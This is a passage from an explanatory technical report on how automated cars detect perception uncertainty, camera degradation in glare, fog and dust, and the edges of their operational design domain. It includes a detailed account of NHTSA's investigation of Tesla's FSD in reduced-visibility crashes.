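4. It raises the score if some networks did not detect the object. If *d* of the five did, the final score is E* = E × [1 + 0.1 × (5 − d)].

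The penalty for missed detections, applied in the last step, matters more than its small factor suggests. Boxes must share a category to be grouped, so a network that labels a person as a cone counts as having missed the person. Some disagreement about the category is therefore counted as missed detections. In one published frame, only two of the five networks detected a person, and the score was 2.07. If the score includes the penalty, the entropy alone was about 1.59, just below the warning threshold of 1.6.

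The score then changes the driving plan. The planner surrounds each object with a zone of high cost and looks for the path with the lowest total cost. A higher score makes the zone larger:

| Score | Level | Characteristic length and width of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | Low | 15 m by 1.5 m for a person, 8 m by 0.5 m for a traffic cone |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | Medium | 15 m by 1.5 m, whatever the category |
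| Above 1.6 | High | 23 m by 2.5 m |

If the software cannot distinguish a cone from a person, the car drives as if the object might be a person, which is a sensible way to use an uncertain label.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on a road sweeper in a striped uniform, whom the detector tended to mistake for a traffic cone when he bent down or squatted. In a 538-frame video, the warnings were accurate 97.71% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the video shows the situation they designed the system for.

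They then fed the detections into a planner on real control hardware connected to a simulated car, which drove at 54 km/h towards a worker 30 metres ahead. When the detector labelled the worker first as a cone and then as a person, a planner that used only the labels drove straight past him. A planner that also took the high entropy into account steered around him. When the label changed from person to cone, the label-only planner began to steer away and then returned to the middle of the lane, while the entropy-based planner completed the manoeuvre. When the entropy was low, the two planners behaved almost identically.

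Peng and colleagues ran a broader test on PeSOTIF, a dataset of about 4,000 objects in over 1,000 images. They describe the images as perceptual SOTIF scenarios, which include rain, snow, airborne particles, difficult light and strange-looking objects. They report that the system identified 90.0% of perceptual risks with a false alarm rate of 10.8%. Under the dataset's protocol, the false alarm rate is the share of warnings that were unnecessary.

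The 90.0% figure comes from an alarm threshold of 1.0, but scores up to 1.2 counted as low in the driving experiments. At a threshold of 1.2, the warnings on PeSOTIF covered only 53.7% of the objects that should have triggered one. The planner in the experiments would therefore have treated many difficult objects as ordinary.

The score uses the total entropy of the averaged probabilities, although Peng and colleagues present it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For a single category, the score is the same for five outputs of 0.5 as for an even split between 0.95 and 0.05, because both average 0.5. This is acceptable for an alarm but makes the score less helpful for deciding what to fix.

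They recommend that the car switch to a degraded mode or pull over when the overall risk is too high. They did not test this. The simulated car only steered around the worker, and they had not yet run field tests. The score also excludes uncertainty in the software that predicts other road users' movements and plans the car's path. In their analysis of California's 2020 disengagement reports, perception accounted for 13.94% of the SOTIF problems and planning for 35.23%. Those reports are a poor basis for precise percentages, but a score that covers only perception clearly misses many of the problems.

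### Calibration

A confidence threshold is meaningful only if the detector is *calibrated*, meaning that its reported confidence matches how often it is right. Becker and colleagues' illustrative rule, which starts a handover when confidence stays below 98%, assumes that a system reporting 98% confidence is right about 98 times in 100.

Engineers measure departures from calibration by sorting detections into bins by confidence. In each bin *b*, they compare the average confidence s_b with the share of detections that match a real object, π_b. Beemelmanns and colleagues use the *detection expected calibration error*,

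D-ECE = Σ w_b |s_b − π_b|

where w_b is the bin's share of all detections. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes. It gives 600 of them an average confidence of 0.9, but only 480 are real, a share of 0.8. It gives the other 400 an average confidence of 0.6, and 240 are real, which is exactly right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

The calculation includes only the boxes that the detector outputs, so a detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss most of the traffic. If the road also contained 200 vehicles for which the detector output no box, the error would still be 0.06.

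Developers usually correct poor calibration after training. The simplest method, *temperature scaling*, divides every raw score by a constant T, chosen using a set of labelled images. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.875, and a confidence of 0.02 becomes 0.125. This reduces the detector's overconfidence, but it does not help with the missed lorry, because a lorry and an empty road that both scored 0.02 both move to 0.125, and no alarm threshold can separate them.

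The method also assumes that images captured on the road come from the same distribution as the images developers used to choose T. Beemelmanns and colleagues explain that standard corrections fail when conditions change because they apply the same adjustment to every input. If developers choose T using images from clear days, it corrects for the detector's overconfidence on clear days. The detector may be far more overconfident in low sun, but T stays the same.

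Their remedy is to vary the correction with how familiar each candidate object is. They work with nuScenes, a large driving dataset, and with detectors that represent each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. From the correct detections in the training data, they estimate which combinations of numbers are common. If a new candidate has an uncommon combination, the software changes its temperature accordingly. Beemelmanns and colleagues report better calibration than the standard methods both in familiar conditions and under shifts such as heavy rain or snow, with a camera-based and a lidar-based detector. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.)

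### Recognising unfamiliar input

The familiarity estimate can also serve as an alarm on its own. This use is called *out-of-distribution detection*, which tries to recognise input unlike the training data. When Beemelmanns and colleagues artificially brightened their images, the familiarity of the candidates fell with each increase in brightness. This is an encouraging sign that the estimate might help detect glare from low sun.

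Unfamiliar scenes often produce activations unlike those from training, as this approach assumes. But a network can also represent a new object much as it represents a familiar one. If it represented a white lorry as sky, the activations would look normal. Unfamiliar scenes can also be harmless. A car with an unusual paint job is unlike the training data, but the detector may handle it well, and requesting a takeover would only annoy the user.

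A single odd image is weak evidence of a lasting change, so some methods accumulate evidence over time. In the classical CUSUM procedure (short for cumulative sum), the software keeps a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln[g(x_t)/f(x_t)])

where f is the distribution of some measurement *x* in normal conditions and g its distribution after the change. Measurements typical of normal conditions push the total towards zero, and measurements typical of the changed conditions push it up. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. The difficulty is that engineers would have to know g, the distribution in conditions they may never have met.

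*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests how much knowledge of the changed conditions matters for software that predicts where other road users will go. With full knowledge of those conditions, the method took 8.2 time steps to raise an alarm. Without it, the delay rose to 12.4 steps and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The false alarm rate stayed stable.

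The paper describes the system as ready for deployment based on these results, which seems optimistic. The false alarm rate is stable because it depends on f, the normal conditions, which engineers can measure, but this stability does not limit how long the method takes to detect a dangerous change. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, a car at 108 km/h would travel nearly 13 metres during the extra 4.2 steps.

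### Conformal prediction

Unlike the other methods, *conformal* methods give a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on how accurate the network is. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies one of them, *conformal risk control*, to the confidence threshold below which a detector discards a box. Lowering the threshold keeps more real objects but also more false detections.

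The developers first choose a miss budget α, such as 20% of objects. They then run the detector on *n* labelled calibration images and compute R(τ), the average share of objects missed per image at threshold τ. They use the highest threshold that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term accounts for the next image by assuming the worst case, in which every object is missed. With 99 calibration images and a 20% budget, the average miss share on those images can be at most 19.2%. With nine images, the limit falls to 11.1%, because a smaller sample needs a larger margin.

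The guarantee limits the expected share of missed objects in the next image to α. Because this is an average over images, a detector could meet a 20% limit by finding every object in four images out of five and none in the fifth. Missing a distant parked car also counts the same as missing the lorry straight ahead.

The proof requires the calibration images and the next image to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Weather violates this because it persists. If the current image shows fog, the next thousand probably will too, even if fog was rare among the calibration images.

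The guarantee weakens when road conditions differ from those in the calibration data. The expected miss share can then exceed α by an amount that depends on the distance between the calibration and road distributions. Nobody can measure that distance while driving, so for α = 20%, the upper limit on the expected miss share becomes 20% plus an unknown amount.

Taylor and colleagues tested the YOLOv8x detector with a 20% budget on DAWN, a set of about 1,000 traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather reduced misses to between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

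The shift from day to night was harder. On the much larger BDD100K driving dataset, a detector using a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated at night brought the miss rate back within the allowed limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one, let alone request a takeover.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a production car, because Taylor and colleagues used a detector trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and did not retrain it for driving. Software that follows objects over several images would also filter out some of the false alarms. But a 20% miss budget is far too lax for a motorway, and a stricter one would cause even more false alarms. The calibration exchanged one kind of error for another without making the detector any better at night.

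Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the driving conditions. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone but could not isolate fog, the condition in which the single threshold had exceeded the budget.

Other conformal guarantees limit false alarms instead of misses. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robotics paper, uses one to bound the probability of a false alarm, and states that the bound applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions. Such a bound helps keep users' trust, but it doesn't ensure that failures are detected, because an alarm that never sounds would also satisfy it.

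### Objects that never receive a score

Most of the examples so far have assumed that the software computes a probability for the place where the lorry is. But an object detector outputs a list of boxes, and each uncertainty score belongs to a box. If the lorry has no box, it has no probability, entropy or familiarity estimate. In SOTIF entropy, an object that only one of the five networks detects gets a higher score because the other four missed it, but an object that all five miss gets no score.

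Lowering the confidence threshold can recover some missed objects, such as one whose box the detector computed with a confidence of 0.02 and then discarded. For other objects, the detector computes no usable box at any threshold. Taylor and colleagues point out that some miss budgets are therefore impossible to meet. They also note that a miss "leaves no trace at run time".

Published guarantees differ in whether they count missed objects. Conformal methods count them if they calibrate the confidence threshold against missed objects, but not if they calibrate only the size or category of boxes the detector has already found. A "90% coverage" figure from the second kind may not account for a lorry the detector missed. Taylor and colleagues describe an intermediate approach from railway-signal detection, which enlarges the boxes until they cover enough of the missed signals. It fails on images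 with no boxes to enlarge, and two of the three detectors in that study could not meet the target.

Developers can estimate how often perception software misses objects. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) did this for a car with four lidar sensors, using recordings made mostly on motorways around Stuttgart. They divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres, compared the detections with labelled objects and calculated the share missed in each cell. The system performed better close to the car and missed slightly more objects in front and on the right. Their model also relates misses to occlusion, weather and reflections.

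A map like this shows how much evidence an empty list of detections provides. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a stopped vehicle in some stretch of lane, and the detector misses 5% of vehicles there and has no false detections. An empty list then lowers the chance to about 0.05%. If glare raises the miss rate to 100%, an empty list leaves the chance at 1%. A planner that assumes the 5% miss rate in both cases underestimates the danger in glare by a factor of about 20. To avoid this, the car needs information about the glare, which an empty list doesn't provide.

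Gansch and Adee recommend redundant designs in which the sensors' fields of view overlap. A radar track with no matching camera box then suggests that the camera software missed an object, though the radar track can also be false. Adee and colleagues mention steel bridges and tin cans as objects to examine when studying false radar detections on motorways.

Another option is to score the whole image instead of the objects in it. The monitor in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) uses a single camera image to estimate the type and severity of any degradation, the image's overall health and which parts of it are unreliable. It runs alongside the object detector and doesn't need the detector's boxes, so it could flag a washed-out image even when the detector finds no objects. It would probably be of little help to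 the car at the roadworks, because that car's camera image is sharp.

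## Detecting glare, fog and dust

A car that misses a lorry in low sun may still be able to detect that its camera is working badly. Glare, fog and dust change the image in ways that software can measure, and another sensor's readings may conflict with the camera's. A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, covers crashes on public roads in which the car may not have detected in time that its cameras were working badly. FSD relies on cameras alone and is a Level 2 system, which means the driver has to supervise it constantly.

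### What low sun does to a camera

Each pixel of a camera sensor collects light for a fraction of a second and can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, or *saturated*, more light doesn't change its reading, so everything above the limit appears the same white.

The sun covers only about half a degree of the sky, so stray light causes most of the damage to the image. Some of it bounces between the glass surfaces inside the lens and produces bright spots and streaks, known as *lens flare*. Some scatters off dust, scratches and grease on the windscreen and spreads a haze over the picture, known as *veiling glare*. When the sun is straight ahead, the haze is thickest around the point where the road meets the horizon, where distant traffic first appears.

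Suppose a patch of road sends 1,000 photons to a pixel during one exposure, and the shaded back of a lorry sends 500. If stray light adds 9,000 photons to both, the totals become 10,000 and 9,500, so the lorry appears 5% darker than the road instead of 50%. If the pixel saturates at 8,000 photons, it gives the same reading for both, and the lorry can't be distinguished from the road.

Software can help with haze but not with saturation. Photons arrive at random, so the count in a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. In the hazy image, the difference of 500 photons is five times the random variation of 100, so a good detector could still find the lorry. The saturated image contains no difference to detect. Cutting the exposure to a quarter would reduce the counts to 2,500 and 2,375, below the limit. The difference would then reappear, but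 it would be only 2.5 times the random variation in each pixel, and anything in shadow would be harder to see.

### How fog and dust differ

Fog reduces contrast with distance. If an object has contrast C₀ close up, its contrast at distance *d* is

C(d) = C₀ e^(−βd)

where β measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car 20 metres ahead keeps 55% of its contrast, one at 50 metres keeps 22%, and one at 100 metres keeps 5%. The software may therefore detect all the nearby traffic and miss the vehicle that it will reach in three seconds at motorway speed.

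Airborne dust also scatters light, but it tends to come in patches. Wind across a dry field, or a lorry's wheels on a dirt shoulder, can raise enough dust to block a clear view within a second or two. Some of the dust may stay on the windscreen after the cloud has passed.

How much a warning can achieve depends on how quickly visibility drops. Fog often thickens gradually enough for a car to slow down as its view shortens. A dust cloud, or a bend that turns the car toward the sun, may leave almost no time between the first bad image and the moment the car needs to brake.

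### How software can notice

The simplest monitors compute statistics for each image, such as the share of saturated pixels, the range of brightness and the sharpness of edges. Low sun saturates many pixels, and fog leaves few sharp edges. These checks need little computation, but their results are ambiguous. A white lorry that fills the view can also saturate the sensor, and an empty road under a grey sky has few edges even without fog. An average over the whole image can also hide the problem, because a glare patch covering 3% of the pixels may cover all of the lane ahead.

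Changes in the image over time help to distinguish the causes. Dirt on the windscreen stays in the same pixels while the scene moves behind it, a glare patch shifts when the car turns, and fog hides distant objects before near ones.

A *blockage classifier* is a neural network that learns these patterns from labelled images. It can mark each part of an image as clear, dirty, foggy or affected by glare, and estimate how severe the problem is. It also shares the weaknesses of other networks. Its training images may not include the kind of dust it encounters, and the people who label them have to decide where mist ends and fog begins. Taylor and colleagues also could not isolate fog from the camera image.

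Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their familiarity scores on artificially brightened images. These only roughly approximate low sun, because brightening an image evenly does not reproduce flare, a dirty windscreen or a saturated patch over the lane ahead. Neither experiment measured how many seconds of warning a driver would get.

Software can also look for *tracks that vanish*. Suppose it has followed a van for ten seconds, and the van is 60 metres ahead when its bounding box disappears. The van may have turned off or gone behind something, but if the map and the other traffic rule that out, the camera has probably lost it. This check needs no measure of image quality, but it cannot help with a vehicle that the camera never detected, such as a stopped lorry that comes into view at the same moment as the sun.

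Any of these monitors can raise mostly false alarms if the condition it detects is rare. Suppose glare blinds the camera in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it correctly reports 95 of the 100 blind minutes and raises 999 false alarms, so about nine alerts in ten are wrong. This gives developers good reason to raise the threshold, delay the alert or make it less intrusive, but each of these changes makes a correct alert less useful.

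### What radar and lidar add

Car radar uses wavelengths of about four millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so its signal passes through fog with little loss. Sunlight does not affect it. It also measures relative speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency.

Simple radar is poor at identifying a stopped lorry. At a distance of 100 metres, a radar with an angular resolution of two degrees cannot separate objects less than about 3.5 metres apart, roughly the width of a lane. Speed does not distinguish the lorry from a bridge, a sign gantry or a metal drain cover, because all are stationary, and a simple radar measures height poorly. A car that braked for every stationary echo would therefore brake for bridges. Developers can avoid this by making the software ignore many stationary echoes, but then the radar no longer helps detect the lorry in low sun.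 Newer imaging radars reduce this problem because they have finer resolution, including in height.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works well at night, but fog weakens each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. When visibility is 100 metres, the echo from a lorry 50 metres away is about 5% as strong as in clear air. Fog droplets and dust also produce their own echoes.

| Sensor | Low sun | Fog | Airborne dust |
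|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Saturation and haze, worst towards the sun | Distant objects fade first | Sudden loss of view, often in patches |
| Radar | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Lidar | More background noise, shorter range | Weak echoes, plus false ones from droplets | A dense cloud can look solid |

A second type of sensor, such as radar, may detect the lorry when the camera misses it. The disagreement is a warning, but the car cannot tell from this alone which sensor is right. If the radar picks up an echo from a lane that looks empty in the camera image, the car needs other evidence, such as a washed-out image, before it gives the radar more weight. A car with only cameras does not have to choose between sensors, but it has to detect glare from the same image that the glare has degraded.

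### Nine crashes under investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that occurred after a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

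On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this as a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall. The analysis can also end without a recall, and an open investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect in the cars.

By then the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD either did not detect the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of those, FSD had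 lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Where FSD lost track of a vehicle, that loss might have served as a warning.

In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure of "engineering controls to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In 2026, it described a failure to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. The alleged defect is now the car's failure to recognise that glare is impairing its cameras and to tell the driver, rather than the impairment itself, which affects every camera to some extent. In SOTIF terms, the investigators have shifted their focus from the performance insufficiency to the trigger for the fallback.

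According to NHTSA, Tesla developed that trigger, a degradation detection system, when it began moving from radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update. Tesla began work on a revised version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. NHTSA does not say that the report prompted the revision.

Tesla concluded that the revised version "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That could mean anything from preventing a crash to sounding an alert a second sooner. It also suggests that the revision would have made no difference in the other six.

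The opening summary of NHTSA's engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". Evidence on the updated system is limited because NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Investigators planned to analyse six more recent incidents, which will be informative about the update if some of the cars had it.

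### What nine crashes cannot show

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate, because we would also need to know how often FSD encountered blinding glare. Nine missed detections would be alarming in 100 encounters but very rare in a million. The list of crashes contains almost only failures, since it omits drives on which the system detected the glare and the driver took over. It also omits most failures, because a missed detection causes no crash when the road ahead is empty or the driver brakes anyway.

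The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying every crash that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The fatal crash was reported to the agency seven months after it happened. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), Tesla filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the events, and the agency opened a separate audit of its reporting. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no consumer complaints for the engineering analysis. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since a driver may not know that FSD failed to detect glare.

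In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asked for some of the missing figures, namely monthly mileage since July 2024 for FSD, Tesla's other driver assistance modes and manual driving. These figures will help, but they start after the fatal crash and do not show how many miles were driven in low sun or fog. Calculating a glare crash rate would require the number of miles driven in glare, and calculating a detection rate would require a sample of glare encounters that ended without a crash.

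Crash counts also depend on which crashes are considered relevant. In the letter, NHTSA includes a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. Tesla uses five seconds in its own safety figures, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). If FSD disengaged in glare eight seconds before an impact, NHTSA would count the crash and Tesla would not. A car at 108 km/h covers 240 metres in eight seconds, and a badly timed handover could well be part of the cause of the crash.

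### The intervals between glare and disengagement

In Request 7 of the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to list the conditions in which FSD recognises poor visibility and stays engaged, those in which it disengages, and those it cannot recognise. For each condition that leads to disengagement, the agency also asks for four intervals.

| Interval | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|
| From the obscurity coming into view to the system's recognition of it | When it is long, for example because the software waits for several bad images |
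| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | When it is long, for example because the system waits for the glare to pass |
| From first detection to an alert | When it is long, since the software has information that the driver lacks |
| From the alert to disengagement | When it is short, since the driver may not have taken over yet |

Suppose the car in low sun is travelling at 108 km/h and the lorry is 200 metres away when the glare begins. If the software needs two seconds to recognise the glare and another second to alert the driver, the car travels 90 metres before the alert. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres. That leaves 35 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the driver to understand the alert and press the pedal. If recognition takes a second longer, the driver has only about 0.2 seconds. An alert immediately before the crash, as in NHTSA's findings, comes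 too late for the driver to stop.

NHTSA also asks what the car does at or before disengagement, such as slowing down or steering. Slowing at the first sign of glare would lengthen every later interval. In Request 8, NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Those distances would show whether better alerts could be enough. If FSD could not recognise a lorry in glare until it was 60 metres away, a car travelling at 108 km/h could not stop in time at the braking rate above, however quickly it reacted.

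Tesla will find it hardest to list the conditions its system cannot recognise, because some of them will be what ISO 21448 calls unknown scenarios.

### Thresholds and the alert

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. They cover two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which are presumably the older and newer versions of the detection system or parts of them. For each, NHTSA asks how many training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, where Tesla set the threshold, and how many true alarms, false alarms and misses the software produced. The agency could use those counts to calculate a detection rate on Tesla's test images, though the rate on the road might differ.

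Request 16 covers changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections in poor visibility and the needless braking or slowing they cause. Reducing needless braking is reasonable, because it is dangerous on a motorway. But a change that stops the car from slowing for harmless haze could also stop it from slowing for real glare. NHTSA asks Tesla to report any such trade-off it observed.

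According to NHTSA, a 2024 update also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its audible chime. In Request 14, the agency asks Tesla why it made the change and what studies or tests it carried out on how the change affected safety and drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. In the letter, NHTSA does not give the month of the change or link it to any of the nine crashes.

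The change to a quieter message could be justified if most degradation alerts were false or needed no action. A red warning with a chime would then annoy drivers and teach them to ignore it, and a quieter message would better match the urgency. But the chime matters most to drivers who are looking away from the screen, who are also the ones who most need the alert. A better detector, or a quiet message that becomes loud when the camera's view gets worse, would reduce the annoyance with less risk to those drivers.

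For each crash, NHTSA also asks for the number of visibility alerts on that drive and the time between the last alert and the impact. It sorts the alerts into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". The last category could include cases where the software detected a problem but did not alert the driver. Those would be failures of alert design, which a better detector would not fix.

### Photon counting and the missing radar

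Tesla's main technical answer to glare is what it calls "direct photon counting". NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla said this eliminated camera degradation in glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes. That could help a good deal with haze, because processing often compresses thousands of brightness levels to 256, which may erase the difference between the road and a lorry that is 5% darker.

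However, raw readings cannot recover anything from a saturated pixel or remove dirt from a windscreen. "Eliminates" therefore seems too strong unless Tesla has also changed the exposure or the sensor. NHTSA asks for a technical description, the test results, and the hardware and software versions that have the feature. For each crash, it also asks whether the car had the feature and whether the feature would have improved detection. Another question is whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its failsafe software because of photon counting. If it relaxed them, any glare that still blinds the camera would be less likely to trigger an alert.

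NHTSA's Request 4 concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA says the document appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency asks for the related messages, reports and test records.

The contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches what cameras miss. That is a guess from the document's title, which could just as well be ironic or refer to a narrow case.

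Electrek also quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone. He maintained that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice, and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. His argument is somewhat convincing for older radars, which had trouble with stopped vehicles. It is less convincing for glare, because a noisy radar is most useful when the camera provides nothing. It is also less convincing now that imaging radars are on the market, as Electrek points out.

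### Tesla's position and the state of the case

*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, by Ott, covers a separate NHTSA investigation, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. Tesla's general defence is that the driver is responsible. It has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times.

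This correctly describes Level 2, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided at least some of the crashes. But a supervising driver can't see the camera image, and a car whose camera has failed in glare behaves just like one whose camera works until it needs to brake. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

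Tesla's publicity may have added to that second misunderstanding. NHTSA wants an explanation of 15 public statements, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". He was replying to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Tesla also points to its safety record. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* reports that Tesla counts about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features and 0.66 million for the average US driver. Nobody has independently audited these figures. Even if accurate, they combine all weather and lighting conditions and leave out crashes that an attentive driver prevented, so they don't show how well FSD detects glare.

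Most of Tesla's detailed answers are not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (December 2024), the company asked for the marked parts of its first reply to be kept secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them. A later reply has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

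The July 2026 letter set a deadline of 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended it to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Those requests cover photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, the current list of driver alerts and the reduction of false alarms. The rest, including the intervals in Request 7 and the change to the alert's colour and sound, stayed due on 12 August. Neither Tesla's answers nor any NHTSA decision to close the case or seek a recall appears to be public.

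Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November 2026 and claims a 25-fold improvement in its rate of critical interventions. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, the company has not defined a critical intervention or given the baseline, and drivers must still watch the road at all times.

Version 15 also changes how the car monitors and alerts the driver, who is the fallback when the system disengages. According to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, the camera that checks the driver's attention now works in more situations when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, which should help in low sun. The update also relaxes attention monitoring in the faster driving profiles and adds a quiet mode with fewer visual and audible notifications. It is unclear whether quiet mode affects the alert for degraded visibility.

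## Detecting the edge of the operational design domain

For the unmapped roadworks, the car needs a monitor that compares current conditions with the ODD and detects a mismatch, preferably well before the car reaches them. Monitors for glare and fog do not help in this case.

### How developers write down an ODD

ISO 34503, an international standard of August 2023, covers how to specify an ODD. Like PAS 1883, a British specification of 2020, it sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and temporary structures such as roadworks), environmental conditions (weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Developers set a limit for each attribute, and the car is inside its ODD only while it meets all of them. An ODD for a motorway system might include these limits:

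| Attribute | Limit | How the car can check it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway with separate carriageways | Satellite position and map | The map may be out of date |
| Speed | Up to 130 km/h | Wheel-speed sensors | Few problems |
| Lane markings | Visible on both sides | Camera | Old and temporary lines both count as markings |
| Roadworks | None | Map, traffic reports, cones and signs in the camera image | New roadworks may be in no map or report |
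| Rain | Light at most | Moisture sensor and weather feed | A feed covers a district, and a shower may cover one bend |
| Light | Daylight | Clock, sun position, camera | Tunnels and deep shade |
| Grip | Enough to brake at 4 m/s² | Thermometer and moisture sensor, as substitutes | Neither measures grip |

Software can apply such limits only if they are exact. "Light rain" needs a figure in millimetres per hour, and someone has to decide whether that figure applies to a momentary reading or an average over several minutes. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) proposes writing ODDs in Pkl, a configuration language that can reject values outside a stated range.

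Each check can return yes, no or unknown, because the car cannot always determine whether it is within a limit. Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), the US manual for the company's Level 3 system, lists three possible causes for the dirty-sensor message: dirt or damage, heavy rain or snow, and a long drive without other traffic, "e.g. in the desert". A radar that has detected nothing for half an hour may be blocked, or the road may be empty. Treating "unknown" as "outside the ODD" is cautious, but a car that did this for every attribute would hardly ever drive itself, because it can almost never determine how much grip the road offers.

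### Four kinds of edge

*Mapped edges* are the easiest to detect. The car can look up the end of the motorway, a tunnel or the last kilometre of an approved route before the trip starts. It needs a correct map and a good estimate of its position. An error of ten metres along the road hardly matters, but with an error of one lane, the software can place the car on the motorway when it is on the exit slip road.

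*Visible edges* appear in the sensor data as the car approaches. They include cones, heavy rain ahead, missing lane markings and an ambulance with its siren on. The car can detect them only within sensor range and only if the detector works.

*Unmeasurable edges* are conditions that matter but the car cannot measure in time. The main example is friction. On a flat road, a car can brake at no more than roughly μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². On dry asphalt μ is around 0.8, and on ice it may be 0.1. At a steady speed, the tyres use so little of the available grip that both surfaces give nearly the same readings. From 60 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 35 metres, but on ice with a μ of 0.1 it needs about 142 metres.

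The car could test the road's grip by braking gently. If it slows at 2 m/s² without any wheel slipping, the friction coefficient μ is at least about 0.2, but that does not establish that the car could brake at 4 m/s². To establish that, it would have to brake that hard, which would be dangerous to do every few minutes on a motorway. Developers therefore use substitutes such as temperature. A rule against driving below 3 °C excludes many cold, dry roads with plenty of grip, and it still allows driving on a warm road with spilled diesel on it.

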